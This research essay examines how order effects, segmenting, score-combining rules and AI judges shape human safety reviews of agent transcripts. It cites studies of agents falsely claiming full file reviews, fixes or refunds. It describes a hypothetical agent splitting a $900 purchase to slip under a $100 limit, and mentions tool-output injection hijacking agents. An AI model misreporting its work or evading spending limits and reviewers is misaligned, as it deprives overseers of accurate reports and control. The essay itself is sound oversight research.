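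*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads six transcript formats and turns each run into an ordered list of steps, with smaller steps nested inside larger ones. Users write their own questions and can make one depend on the answer to another, such as asking what went wrong only if the step was a critical error. A language model can propose questions after reading ten runs and suggest answers, which users can change.

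In one of their examples, a group of agents correctly named an actor, so an overall verdict would count the run as a success. But the step labels show eight wasted search cycles. They also show a check in which an agent reasoned that the man was a software engineer but answered "yes" when asked if he was an actor.

Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement (κ = 0.82) between two language models on 22 answers from six runs. This doesn't show that people agree with each other or with the models. The screen also keeps the agent's final answer in view while the user labels the steps, which could anchor the user's labels. A lab worried about first impressions might hide both that answer and the model's suggestions until the user has responded.

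How much context to show raters is a trade-off. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had people judge single replies from 40 conversations about films, with none, some or all of the earlier conversation. Raters who saw none of it called more replies relevant, apparently because they had no evidence that the replies were irrelevant. With the full conversation instead of none, agreement on relevance rose from a κ of 0.53 to 0.70, but agreement on usefulness fell from 0.64 to 0.56. A reviewer who sees only the last segment of an agent's transcript may be similarly generous, because they can't tell if the user had earlier forbidden the agent's action.

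A reviewer who rates one segment but reads everything before it can still be influenced by the agent's early conduct. One compromise is to show the reviewer the user's earlier instructions and permissions but not the agent's earlier behavior. Siro and colleagues found that showing only the user's first request gave ratings about as consistent as showing the whole conversation. This probably worked because users usually stated one preference early and kept to it. In a long agent task, the user may change the instructions several times, so the reviewer would need an up-to-date list of them.

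Reviewers should also score each segment as soon as they have read it. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched an average lecture followed by either two good or two poor ones. Those who rated the average lecture after a delay rated it higher if the later lectures were good. Similarly, a reviewer who scores every segment at the end may let the agent's last steps affect the scores for its first steps.

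### One reviewer or many

If one person scores all the segments in order, each score can still depend on the earlier ones. In *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985), 82 people watched three lectures by the same lecturer. The third was always the same average lecture, but people rated it higher after two poor lectures than after two good ones. A lab that tries to prevent primacy by rating in segments could therefore end up with recency instead.

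Giving each segment to a different reviewer prevents this, because nobody who scores the ending has read or scored the beginning. Exam boards do something similar when they send each question on a student's paper to a different examiner. *Quality of Marking* (2014), a review by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes an experiment in which 12 examiners marked 50 exam papers both as whole papers and question by question. When they marked whole papers, their impression of a student's earlier answers seemed to affect the marks for later ones (a halo effect). Marking question by question removed this effect and the most extreme errors in grades, but students were no more likely to get the correct grade.

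The marks were also slightly less consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.752 compared with 0.795 for whole papers. This statistic measures how closely students' marks on different questions correlate. Ofqual takes the difference as a sign that examiners may be more consistent when they mark whole papers. But a halo effect would also raise alpha, because it makes a student's marks more alike, so alpha could be lower partly because the halo effect was removed.

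Some evidence from real exams supports marking by question. In AQA's *Gains in marking reliability from item level marking* (2013), Christopher Wheadon and Anne Pinot de Moira studied two geography exams that switched to marking by question and then back. Marking by question was substantially more reliable for the highest-performing students.

Rating in segments suits exams better than agent transcripts, because most exam questions can stand alone. Even so, AQA notes that examiners sometimes have a valid reason to consult an earlier answer. Some examiners in the experiment liked marking whole papers because they could see when an error had carried over from one answer to the next. Nearly every step in a transcript can carry over an earlier error.

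Separate reviewers also have to read more background. Suppose a lab has 100 transcripts of 30 segments each, and the instructions for each transcript take a minute to read. Reading instructions takes 100 minutes in total if one person scores each transcript, but 50 hours if 30 people each score one segment from every transcript. The number of segments to score is 3,000 either way.

### Rules for combining scores

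The rule for combining segment scores can matter more than the reviewers' biases. Suppose two transcripts each have 20 segments, and good segments score 9. One transcript has a single grave violation that scores 1, and the other has four minor lapses that each score 7. Both transcripts average 8.6, but their lowest scores are 1 and 7.

| Rule | One grave violation | Four minor lapses |
|---|---|---|
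| Average | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Half the average, half the mean of the worst quarter | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst segment | 1 | 7 |
| Number of segments with a fault | 1 | 4 |

An average treats the grave violation and the minor lapses as equally bad. *TurnNat* (2026), which measures how naturally speakers take turns, uses the half-and-half rule to keep bad moments from disappearing into the average. Here the rule lowers both ratings but still doesn't distinguish the transcripts. A simple count makes the minor lapses look worse than the grave violation, so a safety reviewer would have to count serious violations separately. Counts also depend on where the transcript is cut, since a violation that crosses a boundary may be counted twice.

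The worst-segment rule suits safety reviews best. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating chatbots, uses the lowest turn score as the conversation's score by default, so that the overall result reflects any failure.

A fixed rule for combining ratings can also introduce an order effect. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a chatbot benchmark, reports one score with equal weights and another that gives early turns more weight, on the grounds that they disproportionately influence how people perceive a conversation. The extra weight may help predict what users will think of a chatbot, but in a safety review it would make late misconduct count for less, even if every reviewer had judged it correctly.

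### False alarms under the worst-segment rule

The cost of failing a transcript for one bad segment is that a single mistaken flag is also enough. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 2% of harmless segments. The chance that a clean transcript of 30 segments gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

With 100 segments, it would be 87%. Long transcripts would therefore look less safe than short ones even if the agents behaved equally well.

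One remedy is to require two independent reviewers to flag the same segment. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless segments, both wrongly flag the same one 0.04% of the time, which over 30 segments gives a false alarm in about 1% of clean transcripts. But if each reviewer catches 80% of real violations, both catch only 64%. Another remedy is to keep one reviewer per segment and fail a transcript only if at least two segments are flagged.

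| When the transcript fails | Clean transcripts that fail | Transcripts with one violation that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags any segment | 45% | 89% |
| Two reviewers flag the same segment | 1% | 64% |
| One reviewer each flags two different segments | 12% | 38% |

The top right figure is above 80% because some transcripts fail when the reviewer misses the violation but wrongly flags another segment. Requiring two flagged segments works badly for isolated misconduct, because a transcript with one violation usually fails only if there is also a false alarm.

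If violations are rare, most flags will be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain one violation. If one reviewer's flag is enough to fail a transcript, about 460 would fail, and nine of those would contain a violation. If two reviewers must agree on a flag, about 18 would fail, and six of those would contain one. The lab would have far fewer cases to investigate but would miss about three more violations.

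This calculation assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but the same odd-looking command may mislead both. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first reviewer's false alarms, 26% of clean transcripts would fail instead of 1%. To save time, the second reviewer could read only segments that already have a flag, but knowing this might make them suspicious. Mixing in some unflagged segments would help.

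A lab could also require stronger suspicion before flagging anything. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a way to do this for automatic scores. The method records the highest score in each of a set of successful runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would exceed it. This controls the false alarm rate per run rather than per step. The same method could also work with human ratings of suspicion.

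However, reviewers miss more violations when they use a higher threshold. In the signal detection model described earlier, a reviewer who catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless segments has a sensitivity of about 2.9. With a threshold high enough to limit false alarms to 5% of clean 30-segment transcripts, that reviewer would catch only about 49% of violations. Two independent reviewers would catch more violations and raise fewer false alarms, but they would need up to twice the reading time.

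False alarms are already a problem for automatic monitors. According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors came from safe runs. False and true alarms often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would not separate them well.

Errors can accumulate in the agent's favour too. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, compared two automatic judges with human raters on 128 runs. One judge read the whole run. The other looked at each step alone, and a success criterion counted as met if any step seemed to meet it. The step-by-step judge wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge, and agreed less with the human raters about whether the agent had succeeded (κ of 0.61 versus 0.77). Judging more steps gave it more chances to mistake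 partial progress for success.

### Evidence for and against smaller units

Krishna and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that rating smaller units makes ratings more consistent. Three people rated each of 120 summaries as a whole, and three judged whether each clause was faithful to the source. In the second method, a summary's score was the share of its clauses judged faithful. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 with whole-summary ratings to 6.8 with clause ratings for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

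Some of this improvement comes from averaging many small judgments, which partly cancels random errors. The two methods also used different rating scales, and the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier project. More importantly, the raters could still share an order effect. The same person judged many clauses from one summary, so this was not a test of separate reviewers.

Krishna and colleagues also tried using only half of the clauses. The scores ranked summaries much as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between raters was 30% to 40% larger. They caution that this could miss problems in summaries with very few errors. If a transcript had one violation, a rater who read a random half of the segments would miss it at least half the time, even if the average looked good.

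Research on splitting ratings into simpler judgments is mixed. In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990), splitting the rating of a lecture this way improved accuracy and agreement between raters. Raters judged separate aspects of the performance rather than separate periods of time, so the result supports rating safety and quality separately more than it supports rating a transcript in segments. *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003) had 303 students rate the requirements of jobs, sometimes while remembering an eight-digit number. Remembering the number changed broad ratings less than detailed ones. Ratings made with and without it had a correlation of 0.74 for broad ratings and 0.66 for detailed ones. A tired or distracted reviewer may therefore make new errors when scoring hundreds of small steps.

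Translation research gives a stronger reason for caution about rating in segments. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of Chinese news. When judging how well single sentences conveyed the original meaning, the translators showed no significant preference. When judging whole articles, they chose the human translation in 104 of the 178 comparisons that weren't ties. In one article, the machine translated one app's name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", an obvious inconsistency that a rater who saw only one sentence couldn't notice. Similarly, Smith and colleagues compared chatbot ratings by turn and by whole conversation and found that no method was best for every fault.

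Raters may miss inconsistencies across a text even when they can see all of it. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, collected 18,420 ratings from ten professional translators. Some documents came from one translation system, while others mixed passages from several systems, so their style and terminology varied. The translators could see the whole document but scored each passage separately. The average scores were almost the same, at 86.1 for the single-system documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones.

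People could notice the difference. When Kim and colleagues showed three raters matched passages and asked which read like the work of one translator, the raters chose the consistent version in 87.3% of trials. But the scoring form for single passages had no place to record a fault in the document as a whole. A transcript reviewer could likewise notice that an agent's actions are harmful in combination but have no segment to mark down for it.

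### What segments hide

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $100 without approval, and the agent buys a $900 piece of software in ten instalments of $90, each in a different segment. Every payment is within the limit, so ten separate reviewers may each give their segment a 9. The average and lowest scores are then both 9, and no reviewer reports a violation, so no rule for combining the scores can reveal that the agent got around the spending limit.

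An act may also be a violation only because of an earlier instruction. If the user says at step 3 not to contact a client before Friday, and the agent sends that client a polite email on Wednesday, at step 200, a reviewer who sees only the email has no reason to object. Conversely, a reviewer may be alarmed to see the agent delete a database if they don't know that the user asked for it.

Automatic judges have similar trouble. *TRACE* (2026), a system that condenses long agent runs for safety checks, mostly missed unsafe runs in which the danger came from how the steps were connected. Examples include an instruction hidden in a tool's output that takes over the agent, or information sent somewhere the user hadn't authorised. Its false alarms came mostly from security-related words such as "disarm" in runs that broke no rule.

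Some evidence suggests that context matters less on average. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a language model scored conversations both as a whole and one exchange at a time, and the average exchange scores closely tracked the whole-conversation scores. But the scores can track each other closely even if a few conversations are dangerous only as a whole, and those are the ones safety reviewers most need to find.

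A running record shown with each segment would help reviewers catch some of these cases. If it listed the money spent so far, the files the agent had opened and the permissions still in force, the reviewer of the tenth payment would see that the agent had spent $900 against a limit of $100. The record would need to contain only facts, because judgments of the agent's actions could pass on a good or bad first impression.

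Someone still has to read the whole transcript to find links that nobody thought to list. That reader could answer one separate question, such as whether any steps together broke a rule that no single step broke, while other people score the segments. Order could still affect that answer, but the answer wouldn't change the score for a password leak in the last segment.

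## Do AI judges and summaries correct the bias or add to it?

AI can enter a human review in three ways, and each can introduce an order effect of its own. A language model can judge the transcript separately, as a second reviewer, and may catch what a person misses because it doesn't get tired over 300 steps. A model can also write a summary or propose a label that the person reads before the transcript. Finally, the agent under review usually ends its work with a report on what it did, which the person reads last.

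### A second judge that also responds to order

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one block of evidence suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. The models rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either once at the end or after each block. Human ratings of the same cases come from an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

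| Who rated the cases | One rating, incriminating evidence first | One rating, incriminating evidence last | Two ratings, incriminating evidence first | Two ratings, incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People and both models showed a recency effect, but the theorem in *Bias by Necessity* is supposed to prove the opposite about language models. The effect was smallest in GPT-5.2. Its gap of 0.23 points with one rating is approximate, because each condition had a slightly different mix of cases and GPT-5.2's ratings varied much more between cases than between orders.

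Averaging a person's rating with a model's would not remove the order effect. The human gap was 0.84 points. Averaging one human rating with one from GPT-5.2 would reduce the gap to about 0.54, while using GPT-4o instead would increase it to about 1.04.

Changing the instructions helped little. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but most of the effect remained. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its effect by 0.39 points. In Tetlock's experiment, people who expected to justify their verdict did not give extra weight to early evidence, so a remedy that works for people may strengthen the effect in a model.

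A model can also add an order effect where people have none. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that the order in which a man and a woman appeared in a question affected the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those of human participants.

An AI judge would be more useful if its errors ran in the opposite direction from a human rater's. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, compared asking a question while the evidence is arriving with asking it only at the end, and found that the timing produces opposite biases in people and models. If so, combining a person's verdict with a model's would partly cancel the order effects, as long as both answered at the same point. Their errors could still run in the same direction if the person scored the transcript along the way and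 the model answered only once.

The reversal evidently doesn't hold for every task, since Bessis and colleagues found a recency effect in both people and models with either procedure. The two studies' results also differ on whether newer models are less biased. Cekinmez and colleagues found stronger position biases in newer models, whereas in the other study GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than GPT-4o. A lab would have to test the model it uses, preferably on transcripts.

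*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models in a way that closely resembles the missing experiment on human reviewers. The same piece of evidence appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with identical neutral filler in the other places. Four of the model versions, including both modes of Qwen3, changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. So models, like people, can show primacy in one task and recency in another.

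The most worrying evidence for safety reviews comes from *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI judges to choose the better of two agent transcripts. The judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long run of successful, harmless turns, a pattern the paper calls "compliance inertia". People worry about the same failure in human reviewers. However, the paper gives no rate for it and didn't test the same violation earlier in the transcript, so the judges may have been averaging over a mostly good transcript rather than favouring its beginning.

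Those judges' accuracy also varied widely on safety in general. On 51 pairs of transcripts, GPT-5 chose correctly 84.8% of the time, while the weakest general-purpose model managed only 40.7%, which is worse than guessing. Two people who judged the same pairs mostly agreed (κ = 0.86), so the right answers were probably not very ambiguous. Across all kinds of task, the judges' accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens.

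### Comparing two transcripts

When a judge compares two transcripts, their order can matter as well as the order of the steps within them. Menon gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of transcripts, one from an artificial test of an agent and one from a real conversation, and asked which looked more like real use. Both models chose the artificial one more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet and 7 to 9 for Opus. Sonnet wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and "reflects a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

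Using both orders equally often balances the position effect, but it didn't make the judges accurate. Sonnet still chose the artificial transcript in 28% to 45% of comparisons. When the models scored each transcript alone, no artificial transcript got a higher average score than any real one. Scoring transcripts separately may be more reliable than comparing them, but Menon used only ten transcripts of each kind and asked about realism rather than safety.

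Order effects in comparisons aren't limited to these two models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that three older models tended to favour the first of two options when both were good and the second when both were poor, so a lab can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed bonus for one position. It could instead run every comparison in both orders and send the pairs with conflicting verdicts to a person.

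### Labels that a model proposes first

A proposed label can save annotators time, but it may also anchor their judgment. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents TrajErrBench, a collection of 486 failed agent runs. Three annotators examined each run to find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. Before choosing a step, all three saw the answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

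Two annotators chose the same step in 91.2% of 400 customer-service runs (κ = 0.91) and 66.7% of 86 coding runs (κ = 0.67). The customer-service runs averaged 29 steps, and the coding runs averaged 120. The students who annotated LongRCA Bench agreed much less often (40.3%), but the researchers don't report showing them any proposed answers.

Part of the difference comes from how Qi and colleagues selected the coding runs. They started with 110 and removed 24 on which no two annotators had chosen the same step. Including those runs would lower agreement from 66.7% to about 52%. Some of the remaining agreement may come from the proposals, because people who see the same three answers are more likely to choose the same step, even if it is wrong.

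To look for anchoring, Qi and colleagues calculated how often each model's proposal matched the final label.

| Model | Match on customer-service runs | Match on coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 48.8% |

These figures rule out the simplest kind of anchoring, in which annotators copy one model every time. They can't show how much the proposals influenced people, because every annotator saw the proposals. The 76.8% match with Gemini in the customer-service runs would be no sign of anchoring if people working alone would have chosen Gemini's step just as often. If they would have chosen it in only half of the runs, the proposals must have had a large effect.

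Annotators could also have just picked one of the three proposed answers instead of forming their own. Qi and colleagues don't report how many final labels matched at least one proposal, and their figures for the coding runs are compatible with anything from 56% to 100%. Adding a comparison group without proposals would settle the matter, as would showing some annotators a deliberately wrong proposal to see how many accept it.

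Labels anchored on models' suggestions could spread an order effect beyond the original reviews. If the models tended to propose early steps as the source of failure and annotators followed them, the labels would undercount late mistakes, and any AI judge trained on those labels would learn from that undercount.

### Summaries read before the transcript

There seems to be no experiment on whether reading a summary first changes people's verdicts on agent transcripts, but there is a similar one on shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people the descriptions of four products, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants then read an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after reading some of the reviews themselves, and rated the product after each stage.

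The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could change an opinion that participants had formed from the summary. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Asking raters whether a summary influenced them is therefore not a reliable check.

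A reviewer who reads in a summary that an agent "completed the migration safely" may likewise start the transcript with a good opinion of the agent. The shoppers could correct a misleading summary by reading a few short reviews, but in a long transcript, the reviewer may skim the step that contradicts the summary.

A summary could be easier to check if each part linked to its evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that organises a transcript without using a language model. It groups each user request with the agent's actions and reply, sorts these groups by task, and keeps links to the original steps. An instruction at step 3 may then appear close to an action at step 200 that breaks it.

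The researchers tested the tool with eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which users had later objected to one of the agent's decisions. For example, an agent might have deleted saved data while cleaning up. The models had to identify the decision without seeing the objection. Seven of the eight did better with the tool than with the original record, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1.

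It is unclear whether human reviewers would benefit too, because Sun and colleagues illustrate human use only with five example cases. The layout might encourage recency bias, since it labels the last task "Current" and all the others "History". In ordinary written summaries, links help a reader check what the summary includes but not find what it leaves out.

### The agent's closing report

A reviewer with a recency bias will give extra weight to the agent's closing report, and one who skips to the end may read little else. These reports are often unreliable, even from recent models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on file-review tasks such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive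 line of a file counted as opening it.

In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that made that false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

Agents' reports on everyday work are also often unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a database problem, but its code discarded every command that should have created the missing tables. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Anchoring may have affected the 37.2% figure, because one researcher labelled the reports and another then verified the labels.

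Confident reports can mislead AI judges too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed, for instance, to have issued a refund when the database showed none. Judges scored task completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale when a transcript contained confident claims of success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five procedures, and the best combination ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

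The closing message can't be the whole problem. One of Advani's procedures removed it, and the judges still did no better than 65%. In another set of runs, the agents wrote no closing messages, and the best judge scored only 54%.

Step-by-step checking worked better in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026). Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct support-desk transcripts without changing the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty transcripts, depending on the fault, but it flagged the matching clean transcripts just as often, so its flags didn't distinguish the two. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault of these kinds and none of the 100 clean transcripts.

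Advani also told judges to go through the transcript turn by turn, but with less success. A single change to a scripted transcript is probably easier to find than a mistake an agent makes by itself, which may explain the difference. Neither researcher moved the closing report to the beginning, so its influence may come from its confident wording rather than its position.

The report can still be useful as a list of claims to check. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim with the earlier steps. It scored 93.1% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A human reviewer could similarly judge the steps first and then check the report against them.

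### When an AI reader helps

An AI reader helps most when it makes different mistakes from the human reviewer. Suppose each of them misses a share m of late violations, and a violation escapes only if both miss it. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that escapes is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If a human reviewer and an AI judge each miss 40% of violations and their misses are unrelated, 16% of violations go undetected. That rises to 28% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 40% if the correlation is 1, in which case the AI judge adds nothing. An AI judge that overlooks violations after a long run of good work would therefore add little to a review by a person with the same weakness. A less accurate AI judge that misses different violations could be more useful.

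A person who sees the model's verdict first may copy its mistakes, which would raise the correlation between their errors. Showing the verdict after the reviewer has recorded a judgment is therefore better, although it can still sway the reviewer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants stated their view before reading an AI's answer, and in 21.0% of cases they then switched to the AI's opposing position.

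Switching to the model's verdict is an improvement if the model is right, so a lab should keep the reviewer's verdicts from before and after seeing the model's and check which was correct. The model should also cite specific steps. If it quotes a leaked password from step 280, the reviewer can look it up, whereas a score of 2 out of 10 on its own mainly gives them a number to adjust towards.

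## How can reading order be randomised and the effect measured?

A lab can randomise the order in which reviewers read transcripts, but usually not the order of the steps within one. Randomising makes comparisons between agents fairer because it spreads an order effect evenly over the transcripts, but it doesn't remove the effect from any single rating.

### What a lab can shuffle

With only a few reviewers, one transcript may by chance fall late in most of the queues, even if a lab shuffles the queue separately for each reviewer. A Latin square prevents this by putting every transcript in every place equally often. In the square below, each of four transcripts also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which balances carry-over from one transcript to the next.

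| Reviewer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Suppose fatigue adds 0.1 to a rating for every transcript the reviewer has already read. Every transcript's average over the four reviewers is then 0.15 too high, so the transcripts still rank correctly. But Reviewer 1's rating of C is 0.3 too high. And if the pass mark were 5, a transcript that deserves 4.9 would pass with an average of 5.05.

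Steps are much harder to shuffle because later ones depend on earlier ones. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao et al., 2026) separates steps that change the code or the computer's state from steps that only inspect it. Swapping two inspections wouldn't alter any files, but the agent may have chosen the second because of what it saw in the first. A lab can safely rearrange parts of a transcript only if the task consists of separate jobs, such as answering unrelated customer requests.

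Existing records can't replace a randomised test. *Does Order Matter?* examined 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 software projects. Of the files that reviewers saw first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th place. But review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's place depends on its name and folder. The average set also had only 2.3 files, so the files in 30th place came from a few unusually large sets, which may have been more prone to bugs whatever the order.

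### Two reviewers with different starting points

Two reviewers could read the same material in different orders, so that each is freshest for a different part. In English breast screening, two specialists check each woman's X-rays, normally working through a batch of women in the same order. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomly assigned 37,688 batches to the same order or opposite orders. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the specialists detected cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, not a significant difference. They also disagreed about equally often, although opposite orders should have increased disagreements if each specialist had been catching cancers that the other missed.

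A later analysis of the trial's data suggests that there was little fatigue to correct. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no significant decline in detection as specialists examined up to 200 women's X-rays without a 20-minute break. The specialists became faster, and the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Recalls fell whichever end of the batch the specialists started from, so healthier X-rays later in the batch don't explain the fall. The estimate for detection is less certain, because its margin of error allows for a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over 200 cases.

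Even if transcript reviewers tire, the benefit of giving them different starting points may be modest. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of violations in the half they read first and 65% in the half they read second. If two reviewers both start at the beginning and make unrelated mistakes, at least one of them catches 96% of early violations and 88% of late ones. If one of them instead starts halfway through and then goes back to the beginning, together they catch 93% of the violations in each half. More late violations are caught, but the average across the two halves rises only from 92% to 93%.

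The reviewer who starts halfway through also lacks context, so they would need a list of the user's earlier instructions, as in segment rating. The screening trial can't show how much the missing context matters, because readers can interpret each woman's X-rays without seeing any other woman's.

### Reading backward from the outcome

Reading backward makes the most sense when a run has visibly failed. The annotators for *CodeTracer* started with the failed test's output and looked for the step that produced the error. They then traced that step back to the earlier decision that led to it, and repeated this until they found no earlier error. The last step they reached was the "error-critical step", the earliest decision that set off the failure.

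Two annotators independently examined a random 15% of the runs, and their agreement on this step was fairly high (κ = 0.73). This agreement can't be attributed to the method alone, because the annotators were the paper's own authors, had the correct solution, and could check doubtful cases on the computer system the agent had used. Each also saw up to 15 runs of the same task, which would have made common mistakes easier to recognise. No comparison group read forward, so it is unclear whether reading backward improved agreement or accuracy.

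The method has a more basic weakness for safety reviews, because it follows only the steps that led to the failure. If an agent leaks a password and then breaks a test for an unrelated reason, tracing back from the failed test may never reach the leak. When no test has failed, a safety reviewer could instead start with the agent's effects on the outside world, such as deleted files, payments and messages, and trace each one back to the user's permission. This would still miss violations that have no outside effect, such as reading a private file.

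Reading backward may also replace one order effect with another, because a reviewer who sees a disastrous ending first may judge the agent's earlier choices too harshly. A lab could have one reviewer read forward and another backward, then investigate the transcripts they disagree on.

### Hiding context until the reviewer has made a judgment

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they know too much about a suspect before they examine the evidence. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down what it shows and how confident they are before seeing the suspect's print. They can revise their analysis afterwards only within limits, and changing a confident judgment may require a second examiner who doesn't know the background.

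A transcript reviewer could similarly judge the steps before seeing the test result, the agent's name or its closing report. A lab could also show the reviewer the last segment first, with only the user's instructions, so that a good first impression doesn't soften their judgement of late misconduct. The reviewer would record a verdict and then read the rest. They could change the verdict if an earlier step explained the agent's behaviour, but the lab would record the change and the reason for it.

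Good evidence shows that context can influence experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after being told that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

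The evidence that hiding context helps is weaker. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave expert fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of information about a case. Hiding the information, or only the irrelevant parts, had no detectable effect on their judgments. Researchers also disagree about how much this kind of bias matters in ordinary casework. In *Do Observer Effects Matter?*, Koppl, Charlton and colleagues (2015) argue that an earlier estimate of the bias's size relied on subjective scoring.

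Another objection is that recording an early judgment may create an anchor. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts appeared to sway their final ones. The two verdicts tended to match, but that alone is weak evidence of anchoring, because jurors who find the prosecution's case unconvincing would probably acquit with or without giving a tentative verdict. A better test would compare these jurors with others who gave no tentative verdict.

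Deciding what the reviewer should see first can also be hard. An expanded version of the procedure recommends starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material. But when Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony, 19 would start with the interview transcript and then the recording, and 16 would start with the same two in reverse order. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. An agent's written reasoning is similarly hard to place, since it may reveal a bad intention or make a bad action sound sensible. Under the expanded procedure, reviewers would probably see the actions first.

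### An experiment that moves the violation

*First Come First Served* is the best template for the missing experiment on transcripts. Its 106 developers each reviewed five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and a different defect in the last. The researchers swapped those two files for about half of the developers. They kept the files similar in length, avoided any links between them and renamed them so that the order still looked alphabetical.

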